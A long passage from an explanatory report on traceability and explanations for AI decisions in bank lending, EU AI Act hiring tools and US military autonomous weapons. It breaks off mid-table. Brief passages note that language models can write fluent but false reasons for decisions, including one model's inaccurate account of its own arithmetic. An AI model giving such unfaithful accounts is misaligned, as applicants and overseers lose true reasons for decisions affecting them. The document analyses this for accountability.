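Banks that use language models still have to satisfy supervisors. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the exclusion as leaving these tools under the general expectations for managing risk. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that examiners had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending. In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that regulators were asking whether banks could track and audit the decisions of AI agents.

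The OCC issued a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026 that does cover generative and agentic AI. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists, among the framework's considerations, that banks keep enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions. The framework creates no new requirements, and it describes keeping traceable records, not giving applicants reasons.

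### A ten-euro phone contract in Vienna

In the European Union, the right to reasons comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A person significantly affected by a decision based solely on automated processing can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified in the judgment as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found that she could not afford the payments. When CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, it said that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data. It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

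An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had not explained enough. The city authorities then declined to enforce that ruling, and CK sued again. To decide what the firm owed her, the second court appointed an expert, who wanted it to disclose:

- the personal data behind each factor;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

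The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the information was accurate.

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, but it did not adopt this list as the standard. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not count as such an explanation, because a person could not easily understand it. A firm must still explain its calculation when the calculation is complex. Under this ruling, the bank would have to do more than print the three lines of arithmetic behind the woman's score.

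The Court suggested a simpler explanation, telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. For the woman, that could be either of the earlier comparisons, debts of 40% or one more year in her job. The bank can find these comparisons by rerunning the model with altered data, even if it rents a closed model and can't inspect the weights. The comparisons also reveal little of the formula. They are more useful to an applicant when they involve something she can change, such as her debts, rather than her age.

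Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a firm that makes this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides what the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court found that incompatible with the GDPR. The procedure also means that a court with access to the formula and the data could check whether an explanation was true, which CK could not do even if the explanation was clear.

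The GDPR right may not apply when a loan officer really reviews the model's recommendation, so it covers fewer decisions than the American right. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a separate right to an explanation.

### Dividing a refusal among its causes

To write an American refusal letter, a lender must rank the factors behind the decision. Many lenders do this with Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the participants. In credit scoring, they assign each piece of the applicant's data a share of the gap between her score and a reference applicant's. SHAP is a popular family of methods for calculating Shapley values. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, building the most accurate model and explaining it afterwards with SHAP or a similar method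 is close to a default in the field.

The calculation starts with the reference applicant and replaces her data with the real applicant's, one factor at a time. The effect of each replacement can depend on what has already changed, so the method averages over every possible order. For factor *i* among *n* factors, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

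The sum runs over every set S of the other factors, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The term v(S) is the model's score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly the factors in S come before *i*. With two factors, it is always one half.

Suppose a model gives approval scores between 0 and 1, and gives a refused applicant 0.20. The lender explains this score with two different references:

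| Data taken from the refused applicant | First reference | Second reference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Debt only | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Credit history only | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With the first reference, replacing debt first lowers the score by 0.20, from 0.60 to 0.40. Replacing it second lowers the score by 0.30, from 0.50 to 0.20. Debt's value is the average of these effects, −0.25. For credit history the two effects are −0.10 and −0.20, so its value is −0.15. Together the two values account for the whole gap of 0.40, and debt is the principal reason.

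With the second reference, the effects of debt are −0.05 and −0.10, so its value is −0.075. The effects of credit history are −0.20 and −0.25, so its value is −0.225. The principal reason is now credit history, although the applicant, the model and the decision have not changed.

Both calculations are correct, but they give different reasons because they compare the applicant with different people. The official commentary allows the same ambiguity with its two averages, though it accepts other methods only if their results are substantially similar to one of the two. A careful lender would therefore base its reference on one of the groups behind those averages, record the choice beforehand and keep to it. Otherwise it could try several references after each refusal and send the least embarrassing reason. The order of the reasons can also matter legally because, as the CFPB noted, the Fair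 Credit Reporting Act requires the key factors behind a disclosed credit score to appear in order of importance.

Shapley values have other practical weaknesses. Twenty factors have about a million combinations and thirty have about a billion, so for most models the software examines only a sample of the orders. Some combinations also describe impossible people. If the applicant has worked in her job for 25 years and the reference applicant is 30 years old, giving the reference applicant the same time in the job produces someone who started work at five. The training data contain no such person, so the model's score for her may be meaningless.

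### When explanation methods disagree

Different methods can also contradict each other about the same applicant. In the earlier attribution graph of the bank's two-unit network, debt contributed 2.25 towards the woman's refusal and time in her job contributed −1.5, so her two years in the job helped her. Shapley values make those two years the main reason for her refusal when she is compared with an accepted applicant who has debts of 30% and five years in the job. The refusal score rises from −2.8 for that applicant to 0.2 for her, and time in the job accounts for 2.25 of the increase and debt for only 0.75.

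Both sets of numbers are correct. The graph multiplied each input by its weights, which in effect compares her with someone who has no debt and no time in the job, so her two years counted in her favour. Shapley values compared her with someone who had five years in the job, so her two counted against her. A third method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs the model on each and fits a simple formula to the results. For her, it would show that the refusal score rises by about 0.05 for each extra percentage point of debt and falls by about 0.75 for each extra year in the job. These numbers describe the effect of small changes, so they don't divide the refusal score between debt and time in the job.

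In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues studied how common such conflicts are. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 said they had run into disagreements between methods in their work. The researchers then compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed about which features mattered most. Practitioners tended to settle these conflicts by rules of thumb, such as preferring a method they already knew.

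A lender can test a stated reason by changing that factor and running the model again. Suppose the lender in the two-reference example approves scores of 0.45 and above. With the first reference's debt, the applicant would score 0.50 and be approved, but with the first reference's credit history she would score only 0.40. With the second reference's credit history she would score 0.45 and be approved, but with the second reference's debt she would score only 0.30. Each explanation passes the test against its own reference, so the lender cannot use the test to choose between the references. The lender can still use it to detect a stated reason that had no effect on the score.

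If the bank retrains its model every night, it must also calculate the reasons with the version that made the decision. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant, and by then the model could have changed thirty times. The version trained the night after the bank refused the woman would have accepted her.

### Language models as explainers and as lenders

Some developers now give SHAP results to a language model and have it write the letter. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* warns that language models write fluently whether or not they stick to the data, and that a fluent but false reason for a credit decision can be more persuasive than the correct one.

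*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) separates two jobs a language model could do in credit risk. In one, it must preserve a ranking of factors supplied by an established method. In the other, it must work out by itself which factors drove another model's decisions. The study concludes that language models are best suited to putting an auditable ranking into words and should not replace the method that produces it. This makes sense for a refusal letter, because the bank can compare the text with the ranking and reject any letter that adds or drops a reason.

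The comparison is harder when the language model itself decides on the loan. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) tested a language model tuned to approve or refuse mortgages and explain its decisions. The model came close to the accuracy of XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, and did better than GPT-5. Professional underwriters and prospective customers also found its explanations clearer and more trustworthy than those of an untuned model, and preferred them. Those preferences are evidence of how well the explanations read, but someone who sees only the explanation cannot judge whether it gives the real reasons, because a clear explanation can be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was.

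*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) shows how a bank could check whether a language model's stated reasons match the factors behind its predictions. The researchers gave loan data to a model without training it for the task, asked it to justify its predictions, and compared the justifications with SHAP values for the same model. They limited this to 250 cases from each dataset to keep the running time manageable. Running time would matter to a bank too, since replacing twenty factors one at a time, in ten different orders, takes nearly 200 runs of the model for each applicant. It would need more runs if the model's answers vary by chance. If a model refuses an applicant in 55% of runs, a single approval after her debt is reduced doesn't show that the debt affected the decision.

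SHAP also needs a list of factors to replace. According to the mortgage study, many post hoc methods presuppose a table with clearly defined features, but a mortgage file may include letters and notes. Suppose the woman wrote that she had moved home to look after her father. That sentence contains information about her job, her costs and perhaps her age, and deleting it also shortens her letter. If the model then approves the loan, the bank knows that the sentence mattered but not which fact in it did. The American rule requires the factors that the lender "actually considered", and for free text there may be no complete list of possible factors.

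### Using only models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that lenders should use models that people can read, so that the reasons come from the calculation that made the decision. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, it misdescribes the decision for the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell which group she is in.

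Rudin argues that readable models often lose little or no accuracy on tables of meaningful data, once developers have prepared the data well. She is answering the usual objection that such models are less accurate. In one of her examples, a model with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate on data from Florida as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending and that can draw on more than 130 factors. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition for explaining black-box models. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead, because it performed about as well as the black boxes they had tried.

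By contrast, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* reports that ensembles of decision trees lead the credit benchmarks, and that they beat readable baselines by a margin institutions are unwilling to give up. Even a small improvement can be worth a lot to a lender that makes 100,000 loans a year, since a model that cuts the default rate from 4.0% to 3.8% avoids 200 defaults. A more accurate model can also benefit applicants by refusing fewer people who would have repaid.

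But the readable baseline in that comparison is logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and handles curves and interactions poorly unless someone builds them in. Rudin recommends more flexible models, including short lists of rules and models that add up a separate curve for each factor. A gap between tree ensembles and logistic regression doesn't show that these models would also be less accurate. She proposes that an organisation introducing a black box for important decisions should also have to report how accurate a readable alternative is, which would provide the missing evidence. This is a reasonable demand for a lender that decides on twenty numbers from a form, since it already has the data for the comparison.

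Her case is weaker for text and images, where a single word or pixel means little alone. She and her colleagues have built image classifiers that justify an answer by showing similar parts of training pictures, such as the head of a bird of the same species. These classifiers are partly interpretable, but much less so than a list of rules, and no comparable model can read a mortgage file as well as a large language model does.

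A lender could use a language model only to extract facts from the file, such as two years in the job and debts of 45% of income, and have a readable model make the decision from those facts alone. The refusal letter could then give exact reasons, and the applicant could correct any fact that the language model had got wrong. The lender would lose whatever else the language model might have inferred from the applicant's own letter, including things the lender could not have given as a reason.

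## The EU AI Act's rules on logs, explanations and later changes

A bank in the European Union that uses AI to decide on loans will also have to comply with the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Annex III lists uses that the Act treats as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring and education. The Act also covers AI used as a safety component of regulated products such as medical devices. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties.

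None of these duties requires a full causal trace from an input through the model to an output. The Act's requirements for logs and documentation are fairly plain. The provisions that come closer to requiring reasons rely on the words "interpret" and "explanation", which the Act does not define.

### Logs and documentation

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically over its lifetime, to ensure "a level of traceability" appropriate to its purpose. This is record traceability. The logs must help identify when the system becomes a risk or undergoes a substantial modification, a legal term for certain changes after sale. They must also help the provider monitor the system after release and the deployer monitor its operation.

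The Act specifies the contents of the log only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a list of suspects. Article 12 requires these logs to record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The provider of a hiring tool must decide for itself whether to record the model version, the instructions and the random draws, all of which an investigator would need to replay a decision.

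The provider and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, such as those on data protection, set a different period. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years. An investigator looking into a rejection a year later might therefore find a complete description of the tool but no record of what it did with the application.

Annex IV requires the documentation to include the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, signed and dated test reports, and information on where the training data came from and how the provider selected it. This is a limited form of data provenance, because it does not trace single outputs back to the data. The documentation must also show that the system meets the Act's requirements. This is requirements traceability for the system as a whole, without the links to individual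 parts that DO-178C requires for aircraft software.

### What it means to interpret a score

Suppose a software company sells a hiring tool built on a general-purpose language model, which it rents from the model's developer. The language model reads a CV and rates the applicant from 0 to 10 on experience, skills and continuity of employment. The company's own formula then combines the ratings:

score = 5 × experience + 3 × skills + 2 × continuity.

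An employer's recruiters usually invite applicants who score 65 or more. One applicant mentions in his CV that he spent 14 months out of work because of an illness. The model gives him 7 for experience, 7 for skills and 1 for continuity, so he scores 35 + 21 + 2 = 58. A recruiter sees the score, skims the CV and rejects him.

Article 13 requires the tool to be transparent enough for the employer to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The employer might only need to know what a score of 58 means, for example that recruiters have invited one in five applicants with similar scores. It might also need to know how the tool works in general and where it tends to go wrong. On the most demanding reading, it must be able to find out why this applicant got 58, which requires causal traceability.

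Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, rejects the demanding reading as a general rule. Schnurr, a professor at the University of Regensburg, wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE. CERRE members including Amazon and Microsoft gave the project support or input, though CERRE says they are not responsible for the content.

He separates interpretability in the broad sense, understanding how a system works, from the narrow sense, understanding why it produced a certain output. In his view, good documentation of a system's capabilities, limits and risks will generally satisfy Article 13. Guidelines for particular fields could then identify where the risks call for a readable model or a post hoc explanation. He cites a 2023 analysis of the draft Act by Panigutti and colleagues, which also found no duty to use explanation methods,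 but that draft did not yet contain the right to an explanation now in Article 86.

Article 13 gives Schnurr some support. It relies mainly on instructions for use, which the provider writes once for all outputs, and some of their contents are required only "where applicable". Article 14, on human oversight, is harder to satisfy with general documentation, because the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly and to disregard or override it. A recruiter, for example, has to decide whether to override each applicant's score, and knowing that the tool is right about 85% of applicants doesn't help her identify which scores are wrong.

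Article 14 adds that interpretation should take account of the available tools and methods. A provider whose model has no reliable explanation method may therefore owe the recruiter less than one whose model is easy to interpret. By contrast, the CFPB's withdrawn circular on American credit decisions ruled out models if the lender could not give specific reasons for their decisions.

Schnurr suggests that a measure of uncertainty can sometimes reduce a risk more effectively than an explanation. If the provider ran the language model on this CV twenty times and the continuity rating varied from 1 to 6, the score would vary from 58 to 68. A recruiter who saw that range would know she had to read the CV properly, even without an explanation of the score.

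### What the rejected applicant can ask for

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

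Article 86 gives the applicant this right only where other EU law does not already provide it. He may need it because a recruiter, and not the tool alone, rejected him. If nobody had looked at his CV, he could have relied on the GDPR right that the Court of Justice interpreted in Dun & Bradstreet.

According to Schnurr, Article 86 calls for an explanation of the system's role in the procedure rather than of its output. Under this reading, the employer could reply that the tool gave the application a score of 58, that recruiters usually invite people who score at least 65, and that a recruiter made the final decision.

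This reading gives little weight to the words "main elements". If the recruiter relied on the score, and continuity lowered the applicant's score more than anything else, continuity seems to be one of those elements. Under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, the explanation should also give people a basis for exercising their rights. The applicant can't tell from the number 58 whether his illness lowered his score, and he would need to know that to decide whether to bring a discrimination claim.

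Even the broader reading does not require a full causal trace. The employer could name continuity as a main element without anyone knowing how the language model produced a rating of 1.

### What each company can record and explain

| | Can log | Can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The text it received and returned, the checkpoint, the settings and the random draws | How it trained and tested the model and, with a lot of work, some of the steps behind a rating |
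| Provider of the tool | The CV as the tool processed it, the instructions, the ratings, the formula and the score | How the ratings produced the score, and how they change if the CV changes |
| Employer | Who saw the score, what they decided and when they overrode the tool | What the job requires and how much recruiters rely on the score |

The rating of 1 is harder to explain than the formula. The developer has the weights needed for an attribution graph, but the Act requires the developer to document the model's capabilities and limitations for companies that build on it, not to explain single outputs.

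The provider can't inspect the rented model's internals, but it can alter the CV and run the model again. Suppose it deletes the mention of the illness but leaves the 14-month gap, and the continuity rating rises from 1 to 5, bringing the score to 66. If the result held up over repeated runs, it would be strong evidence that mentioning the illness had taken the applicant below the usual threshold. The employer may have no way to run this test, yet Article 86 requires the employer, not the provider, to give him the explanation.

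Contracts could close part of this gap. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the provider and the developer to specify in writing what information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Authorities can now fine companies that break this rule. But the agreement only has to cover the provider's obligations, and Article 86 binds the employer. Article 13 is similarly limited, because the degree of transparency it requires depends on duties in a part of the Act that does not include Article 86. An employer that wants to give applicants useful answers would have to negotiate for such tests in its own contract with the provider.

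Some information may be missing from all the records. The developer will know if it has put a new checkpoint under an old model name, but the provider's log may show only the name. The recruiter may never write down why she agreed with the score. The companies' logs may also be hard to match without shared identifiers.

An employer that uses a general chatbot to select applicants is in a weaker position, because this high-risk use makes it the provider, with all of a provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must normally help the new one with documentation, known failures and access for testing. It is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A sentence to that effect in the chatbot's terms of use could leave the employer with duties it cannot fulfil.

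### Retraining on recruiters' choices

The Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so the definition covers both locked models and models that learn in service. If a high-risk system continues to learn, Article 15(4) also requires its provider to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs to later operations.

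Suppose the provider of the hiring tool recalculates its formula every week from recruiters' choices, without changing the rented language model. In one week, 100 people with unbroken careers and 100 equally able people with career gaps apply. The busy recruiters read only the CVs that score at least 65, 60 from the first group and 40 from the second. They invite half of the people whose CVs they read in each group, so 30 people with unbroken careers and 20 with gaps get an interview.

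If the provider counts everyone else as rejected, the success rate in the data is 30% for people with unbroken careers and 20% for people with gaps. The new formula will probably give more weight to unbroken careers, although the recruiters treated both groups alike. The following week, even fewer people with gaps will reach 65.

Training only on CVs that recruiters have read would remove the difference in this example, because the rate among those CVs is 50% in both groups. The provider could also send recruiters a few randomly chosen low-scoring CVs to check whether the tool underrates them.

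To look for bias, a provider may need sensitive data, such as applicants' health or ethnic origin. The Omnibus allows providers to use such data as an exception, when other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. This deletion rule suits a one-time correction better than repeated checks on a tool that could develop a new bias every week.

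### When an update needs a new assessment

Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For a hiring tool, the provider carries out this assessment itself, without an outside body. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

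The same paragraph makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Without this exception, weekly retraining might require 52 assessments a year. If each of 300 employers had its own version of the formula, there would be 15,600 versions a year to consider.

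The Act does not say how precisely the provider must determine a change in advance. It can't list the future formulas, because they depend on choices that recruiters have yet to make. On the other hand, a plan that promised only that the tool would improve with use could cover almost anything. Annex IV points to something in between, because it asks for a detailed description of the planned changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. For the hiring tool, a plan might contain these rules:

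- The provider recalculates the formula once a week, using only CVs that recruiters have read.
- No weight may differ by more than 0.5 from its value at the initial assessment.
- A new formula must pass fixed tests of accuracy and equal treatment, or the old one stays in use.
- The provider keeps every version, with the dates on which each employer used it.

The limit on the weights works only because it is measured from their values at the initial assessment. If each weight could move by 0.5 from the previous week's value, the weight of continuity could rise from 2 to 7 in ten weeks. Even with the fixed limit, the applicant's score could range from 50.5 to 65.5. Two permitted versions could therefore put him on different sides of the threshold of 65, which is why every version is kept under the plan. The American scheme for medical devices also allows changes under a plan, but the regulator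 reviews that plan first.

Article 13 requires the instructions for use given to employers to describe planned changes. Schnurr also recommends a list of changes with each release, like a software changelog. An employer using this tool would receive one every week, and a list of new weights would mean little to a recruiter without a note on which applicants they affect.

Some changes would fall outside the plan. If the provider started selling the tool for promotion decisions, its intended purpose would change. If the developer replaced the language model, the ratings could change enough to affect compliance, perhaps without the provider's knowledge. The provider could detect this by running the same 200 test CVs every night and logging the ratings. This would also help make substantial modifications identifiable from the logs, as Article 12 requires. An employer that makes a substantial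 modification, for example by retraining the tool in a way the plan does not cover, becomes the tool's provider.

### New dates and unfinished standards

The duties for hiring and credit tools were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its recitals explain that standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) advises organisations not to treat the delay as a broad pause on AI regulation.

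The new dates apply to the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and the duties of providers and deployers. Articles 43 and 86 are in other parts of the Act, so they have formally applied since August 2026. The applicant probably can't use Article 86 yet, because lawmakers postponed the rule that classifies a hiring tool as high-risk.

If a provider sells at least one copy of a tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without complying with the duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Providers and deployers of tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

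It is unclear how this applies to a tool that retrains every week. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification, but the Act defines a substantial modification by reference to an initial conformity assessment, which an older tool may never have had. The provider would argue that retraining was always part of the design. A regulator could answer that an update is a significant change if it makes the tool treat people with career gaps worse, even if the provider planned it.

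Standards are supposed to set out in detail how providers can comply. A system that follows a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Two logging standards are relevant to Article 12. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), or ISO/IEC 24970, is a draft international standard that sets out common logging capabilities and a model for the information in logs. Its European counterpart is CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), or prEN 18229-1.

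*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that both standards were unfinished. The international standard had reached its final draft, and the European one had reached the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment on it. The European draft was due to reach this stage by 12 February 2025 but reached it on 28 May 2026. Publication of the international standard in Europe is planned for June 2027, less than six months before the duties for hiring tools begin.

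An earlier draft of the European framework put logging, transparency and human oversight in one document, but these are now separate parts. CEN/CENELEC describes the transparency part as not specific to any sector, so it may not settle when a hiring tool needs a causal explanation. The German standards body DIN set 7 October 2026 as the deadline for public comments on the human oversight part.

The Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15 and the rules on substantial modification. The Omnibus adds a requirement for guidance on monitoring systems after sale, with a template, by 2 September 2027. A provider planning weekly updates would then have three months to adapt its monitoring before the duties begin.

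### Whether the duties are too vague or too weak

Industry's main objections are cost and vagueness. Lawmakers partly accepted the complaint about cost, since the Omnibus describes compliance as more burdensome than expected and offers smaller companies a simpler form of documentation. On vagueness, Schnurr explains that abstract terms let the Act cover many technologies, but uncertainty about what they require can raise costs and discourage useful systems. Interpretability is also hard to measure and depends on the reader, so a provider can't easily know when its system is interpretable enough.

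Storing logs is a small part of the cost. If the tool records 20 kilobytes per applicant and handles 400,000 applicants a week, six months of logs take up about 208 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. Testing, documentation and legal advice are likely to cost far more, and these costs are hard to predict while the rules are unclear.

People who want stricter duties can reply that vague rules also help providers, who can choose the least demanding interpretation and wait for a regulator to object. The short American refusal letters show that a precise duty need not be burdensome. Rudin's proposal to use only readable models for high-stakes decisions would go further.

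Schnurr raises the same objections that are made about credit: readable models can be less accurate, and post hoc explanations can be wrong. He also cites research in which explanations of one decision affected people's later decisions too, and in which people were more likely to follow explanations that confirmed their existing beliefs. A false but plausible explanation could therefore make a recruiter's oversight worse. Schnurr also reports the argument that human decisions can be just as opaque, but notes that there are established ways to hold people accountable.

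The argument from accuracy is weaker in hiring than in medicine. As Schnurr himself points out, a medical AI system often has a measurable outcome to predict, but it is unclear how anyone would determine whether an employer had picked the right candidate. Without a way to measure accuracy, an employer can't show that a readable model would be less accurate. The employer could measure how well a tool predicts recruiters' choices, but a tool could do well by copying their prejudices. There is a good case for hiring guidelines that require a readable formula applied to facts that applicants can check, such as dates of employment, instead of a language model's rating of their careers.

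## The US military's requirement that AI be traceable

The US Department of Defense wrote traceability into its weapons policy in 2012, long before the European Union regulated AI. It has since reworded the requirement several times, changing who must understand a system and what they must understand about it. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is now trying to field AI much faster but has not finished many of its plans for applying its own principles.

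### From "traceable feedback" to "explainable"

Directive 3000.09 is the Department of Defense's policy on weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The first version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required such a weapon's interface to provide "traceable feedback on system status".

Suppose an automatic gun protects a base against drones. Its screen might show that the gun went from searching to tracking at 14:02 because camera 3 had reported an object. That would help the operator decide whether to step in and could reasonably count as "traceable feedback", but it would not show why the software classified the object as a drone.

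In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, proposed "traceable" as one of five ethical principles for all the department's AI. The Board's *AI Principles* applies the word to the department's engineering as a whole, which should be advanced enough for "technical experts" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation. The Board wanted developers to hand over design documents and datasheets, which record how, when and why a dataset was collected. For systems in use, it suggested logs of who used them and for what purpose, and reviews after a mission. It discussed explanations of single recommendations under a different principle, reliability, and thought the need for them should depend on the stakes.

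The Secretary of Defense adopted a revised principle in February 2020. It applies to the AI capabilities themselves, and now requires "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding. The principle does not specify who is relevant, so this could include the operator and the commander who orders the weapon's use, or only the engineers.

The current directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), repeats this principle and also requires designers to give weapons appropriate technologies and data sources that are transparent to, auditable by and "explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, noted in a commentary that this requirement was new and that deep neural networks often have problems with transparency and explainability. The 2023 revision also changed "traceable feedback" to "transparent feedback".

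The literal wording of the new clause requires people to be able to explain the technologies and data sources, not each output. An engineer could explain how a network works and what it learned from without knowing why it mistook a particular truck for a missile launcher. But the clause also ties the design to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that nobody intended to target. There is a good argument that a general description is not enough for a weapon that can kill.

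The wordings affect different systems differently. One common kind of system is a target-recognition network. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit for Congress, gives the example of Maven, which has detected and identified objects in military images and video since the department set it up in 2017. Another common kind is a language model that summarises intelligence reports for staff officers.

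| Wording | Target-recognition network in a weapon | Language model that advises staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2012: traceable feedback on status | The operator can see what the weapon is doing and what triggered it | Not covered, because it is not part of a weapon |
| 2019: understanding by technical experts | Engineers have the datasheets, design documents and test results | Engineers need the same documents, but a commercial supplier may keep some of them secret |
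| 2020: understanding by relevant personnel | Operators probably also need to know where the network tends to fail | Officers probably need to know what the model gets wrong and which sources it used |
| 2023: explainable technologies and data sources | Someone can explain the network and its training data, and perhaps single identifications | Not covered, but the 2020 principle still applies |

If the language model's output includes the claim that a convoy is carrying ammunition and cites three reports, an officer can check the claim against them. This record traceability is useful and may be all that the 2020 principle requires, but it doesn't show that the output depended on those reports rather than on something else, such as the road the convoy was using.

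### The path to fielding

An autonomous weapon normally needs two approvals, each from three senior officials. The steps are:

1. **Review before formal development.** The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, check that the design leaves commanders and operators appropriate judgement over the use of force. They also check for a preliminary legal review, a test plan and a plan for following the AI principles.
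2. **Verification and testing.** Engineers check the hardware and software, and testers try the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts.
3. **Review before fielding.** The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The three officials check the test results, the final legal review and the operators' training. They also check that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, its input data and its use.

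The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI elements of a weapon. For AI, the under secretary must work with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to formulate testable requirements for the ethical principles. "Traceable" is one of those principles, so testers were supposed to be able to check it. Unlike DO-178C, which applies to aircraft, the directive does not require a trace from each requirement to a part of the software.

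Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, do not need the senior reviews. Neither do supervised weapons that defend a staffed base from sudden or massed attacks by firing at objects such as drones or missiles. Both kinds must still go through verification and testing.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 directive did not let the waiver cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, although another part of the directive still requires legal reviews.

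### When a change requires new tests

After the initial operational tests, further changes need appropriate verification and testing to ensure they have not weakened critical safety features. The tests must also identify any new "operating states". Each new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change in how the system can move between states may require retesting the whole system. The 2012 directive required tests after every change. The 2023 version adds the words "appropriate" and "as directed by" the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which gives that office more freedom to decide how much testing is enough.

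The rules do not mention machine learning, and the part about operating states does not fit it well. The gun at the base might have four states: safe, searching, tracking and firing. If a programmer adds a state in which it fires at anything closer than 200 metres, testers can see and test the new state. Retraining the network leaves the same four states and the same permitted moves between them, but the gun may start going from tracking to firing when a gull appears. Structural coverage in aircraft software has the same weakness.

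The general rule about changes should still cover new weights, since they change the system. Weapons that originally needed senior reviews also need new ones if their algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. Each version is compared with the approved one rather than the previous one, so a long series of small changes could eventually require a new review.

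The directive also requires testers to confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", so that the military can correct unintended behaviour quickly. The draft aviation standard excludes models that learn in service, whereas the Pentagon requires developers to be able to change a fielded model and testers to keep up with the changes.

### A drone classifier retrained every week

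Suppose the gun's network classifies each object as an enemy drone, a friendly drone or a bird. Every Sunday, engineers add the latest footage to the training data, retrain the network and install the new version, whose weights stay fixed until the following Sunday. The gun does not need a senior review because it only defends the base, and an operator watches it and can stop it.

One Sunday the engineers compare the new version with the old one on 1,000 recordings:

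| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
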